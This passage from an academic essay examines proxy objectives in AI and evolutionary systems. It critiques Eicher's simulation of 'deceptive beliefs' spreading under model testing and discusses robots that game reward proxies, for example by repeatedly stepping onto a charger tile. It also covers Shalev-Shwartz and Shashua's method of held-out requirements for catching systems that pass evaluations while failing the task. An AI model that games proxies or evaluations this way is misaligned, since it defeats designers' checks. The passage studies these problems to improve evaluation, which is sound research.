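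If we follow McDermott's advice and use neutral names, the robot's rule becomes "if bit 1 is 1, send output 0". Renaming the rule doesn't change anything an experimenter can count, such as its strength, the number of copies it leaves, or the fact that it fires on four of eight inputs. But the claim that the robot is looking for its charger needs further evidence. Similarly, a neutral description of a "proxy goal state" is a state that adds a point to the score. The word "goal" refers to the designer's purpose, not to anything the robot aims at.

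The change has a greater effect on Eicher's simulation, in which each "belief" is a pair of numbers. An ordinary belief is about something and can be true or false. The belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny, but nothing could make a pair of numbers such as (0.4, −0.2) true or false. In some runs each belief also has 16 random coordinates, which determine how strongly each test question activates it. Similar questions activate beliefs with close coordinates, but those beliefs have no shared subject.

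In the simulation, even a belief with a signal of 0.01 and a value of −0.01 counts as fully deceptive. Eicher nevertheless warns of "maliciously deceptive models", although the results would be the same if the value were called something unrelated.

Eicher proposes an extension that would come closer to the ordinary meaning of deception. A model would choose its set of beliefs to maximize its test score minus λ times their total value. If λ were zero, only the test score would affect the choice, but a λ above zero would favor beliefs that look good and do harm. Even this model would have no representation of what the evaluator thinks, which ordinary deception seems to require.

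Defenders of rule-based systems can rightly point out that readable rules show which condition they respond to. Even a reader who distrusts every name in the program can work out which inputs match 1##. But this covers only the symbols. "Lamp" is also just a label for the first bit, and someone has to test the sensor to confirm it.

What a part does can also justify its name. In Ackley and Littman's agents, a rise in the evaluation network's output makes the last action more likely. That is much of what people mean by evaluating a situation, and the network would still do it if it were named G0034.

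### Human judgement as the reference

One remedy for substitution is to let people judge the behaviour directly. A person who sees a robot sitting on its charger all day can recognize the failure, even if nobody thought to penalize it in the formula.

People's judgement of how to behave is a better reference than what they actually do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua discuss a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop, and most would presumably agree that a car should stop. Imitation also gives rare dangers very little weight. Suppose a hazard appears in one of every 10,000 situations, human drivers always avoid it, and a model gives the safe path a probability of only 50 per cent. Under the usual logarithmic score, the model's loss is 0.69 for each hazard but only 0.00007 averaged over all situations.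 The model can offset this by getting very slightly better at predicting where people drift within a wide lane.

Judges are also limited because they report what they believe is good, which is the first half of Eicher's distinction. A judge watching from across the room may not notice that a docked robot has a faulty connection. Judges can also disagree, but Eicher's simulation treats all evaluators as alike. Eicher suggests adding several with different criteria and, for real systems, recommends review by a party with no stake in a model's survival, such as a government standards body.

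If the program uses the judgements to choose parents, they become a proxy, like the battery meter. Human judgement also does little to resolve indeterminacy. In a room where the lamp stands at the charger, a judge sees the same good behaviour from a robot that seeks lamps and one that seeks chargers.

### Many partial proxies

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with a large family of partial ones. They build on PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a theory of how many random examples a learner needs before success on them implies success on further examples from the same source. They apply this theory to requirements, asking how many random requirements a learner must meet before meeting them implies it will meet further ones from the same source.

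Each proxy is a triple: a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly the system does on a case; a distribution *D* of cases; and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. A further distribution *T* determines how likely each proxy is to be drawn. The aim is to find a system *h* that minimizes

$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\Big[\mathrm{E}_{x\sim D}\,\ell(h,x)>\tau\Big]$$

which is the probability that the system violates a randomly drawn requirement.

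The cleaning robot might be required to visit the charger at least once a night, start each morning with 80 per cent charge, and clean every room by noon. The robot that steps on and off the lit tile meets the first requirement and fails the other two. Because each requirement is a threshold, its extra arrivals earn nothing and cannot make up for the failures.

The thresholds also weaken the pressure to sacrifice features that the proxies omit. In Neth's example with two valuable features, maximizing *x* drove *y* to zero. If *x* only had to reach 3.5, a state with *x* = 3.5 and *y* = 3 would meet the requirement, and its true value of 6.5 would be better than the starting value of 6. But a state with *x* = 3.5 and *y* = 0 would also meet it, so the threshold removes a reason to lower *y* without preventing *y* from falling.

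The main safeguard is to keep some requirements out of training and use them to test the finished system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many are enough. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and a designer wants to detect any system whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5 per cent of requirements. If the designer draws 120 new requirements and tests 35 cases of each, such a system has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 120.

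Measuring the size of the problem takes far more work. The *mis-alignment gap* is the average squared violation over the whole family minus the average over the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. They also prove that, in general, halving the error takes about four times as many requirements, whatever the method. Few designers could write so many by hand. They suggest that an AI agent could generate them, but note that it might share the learner's blind spots.

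Evolutionary search adds a further difficulty, because the guarantee applies only to a system that was fixed before the test. If a search produces 1,000 flawed candidates and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 50 will pass. Using 397 requirements instead of 120 would reduce the chance that any of them passes to 5 per cent, but only if all the candidates existed before anyone drew the requirements. If later candidates descend from those that passed, the search has selected for passing those particular requirements, so the designer needs new ones for each round.

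Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method that repeatedly increases the weight of the requirements that a system violates most. The method assumes that a single system could satisfy nearly every requirement with room to spare, and that ordinary training can find a good system for any weighting. With 100 requirements, and an average margin of 0.1 below the thresholds in each round, their theorem guarantees success at 95 per cent confidence after about 24,000 rounds of training. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the paper reports no experiments. The method produces a collection of systems, and the user picks one at random for each task. The collection meets the training requirements on average, but any single system may fail some of them.

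Using many proxies reduces the substitution problem but does not remove it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of proxies, and that a collection of near-duplicates may leave important parts of the task unspecified. If every requirement is tested in a room where the lamp stands at the charger, a robot that seeks lamps can pass all 120 tests. If some are tested in rooms where the lamp stands elsewhere, they act as separation tests, and the family of requirements also narrows the indeterminacy. Labels can still mislead, because a requirement called "safe driving" may not measure safe driving.

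### Findings under neutral names

McDermott's advice can also be used to test the findings. The table restates five of them without words such as "goal" and "belief", and then gives the claim that needs further evidence.

| Finding | Under neutral names | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong overgeneral rules | A rule with a high average reward leaves more copies and lowers the total reward | The reward reflects what the designer wants |
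| Block-expanding rules | Rules that score above 0.9 on lopsided patterns are often wrong on balanced ones | None, because the task is itself a formula |
| Braganza's professions | The average angle moves toward the scored direction, faster when more agents are replaced | Scientists and other professionals behave like the agents |
| Eicher's beliefs | The average of an unread number rises in proportion to its correlation with the number that selection reads | Tests of AI models spread deceptive beliefs |
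| Key-and-chest agents | Agents make detours to collect keys that they cannot use | The agents value keys for their own sake |

Braganza makes both kinds of claim about a single model. The average angle moves as the model's rules dictate, whatever the variables and agents are called. But Braganza also describes goal-oriented agents as discouraged, when under neutral names they only choose lower values of *e*. Whether they are discouraged depends on how well the formula for their choices describes real people, and running the simulation cannot establish that.
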